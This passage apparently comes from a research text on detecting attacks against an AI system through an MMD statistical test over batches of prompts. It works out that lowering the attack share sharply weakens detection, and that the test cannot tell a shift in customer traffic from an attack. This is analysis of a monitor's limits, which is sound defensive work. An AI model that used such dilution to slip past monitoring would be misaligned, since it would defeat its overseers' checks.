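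When an attack does produce a signal, spreading the attack over more traffic weakens that signal quickly. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ falls with the square of the attack share, while its random variation falls only in inverse proportion to batch size, so a share one tenth as large needs batches 100 times as large. By this estimate, detecting a 0.5% share as well as the MMD detector detects a 5% share would take 150,000 prompts, including 750 attacks, instead of 1,500 prompts, including 75 attacks. Collecting that many prompts also gives clean traffic more time to change, and the test can't distinguish a change in what customers ask from an attack.
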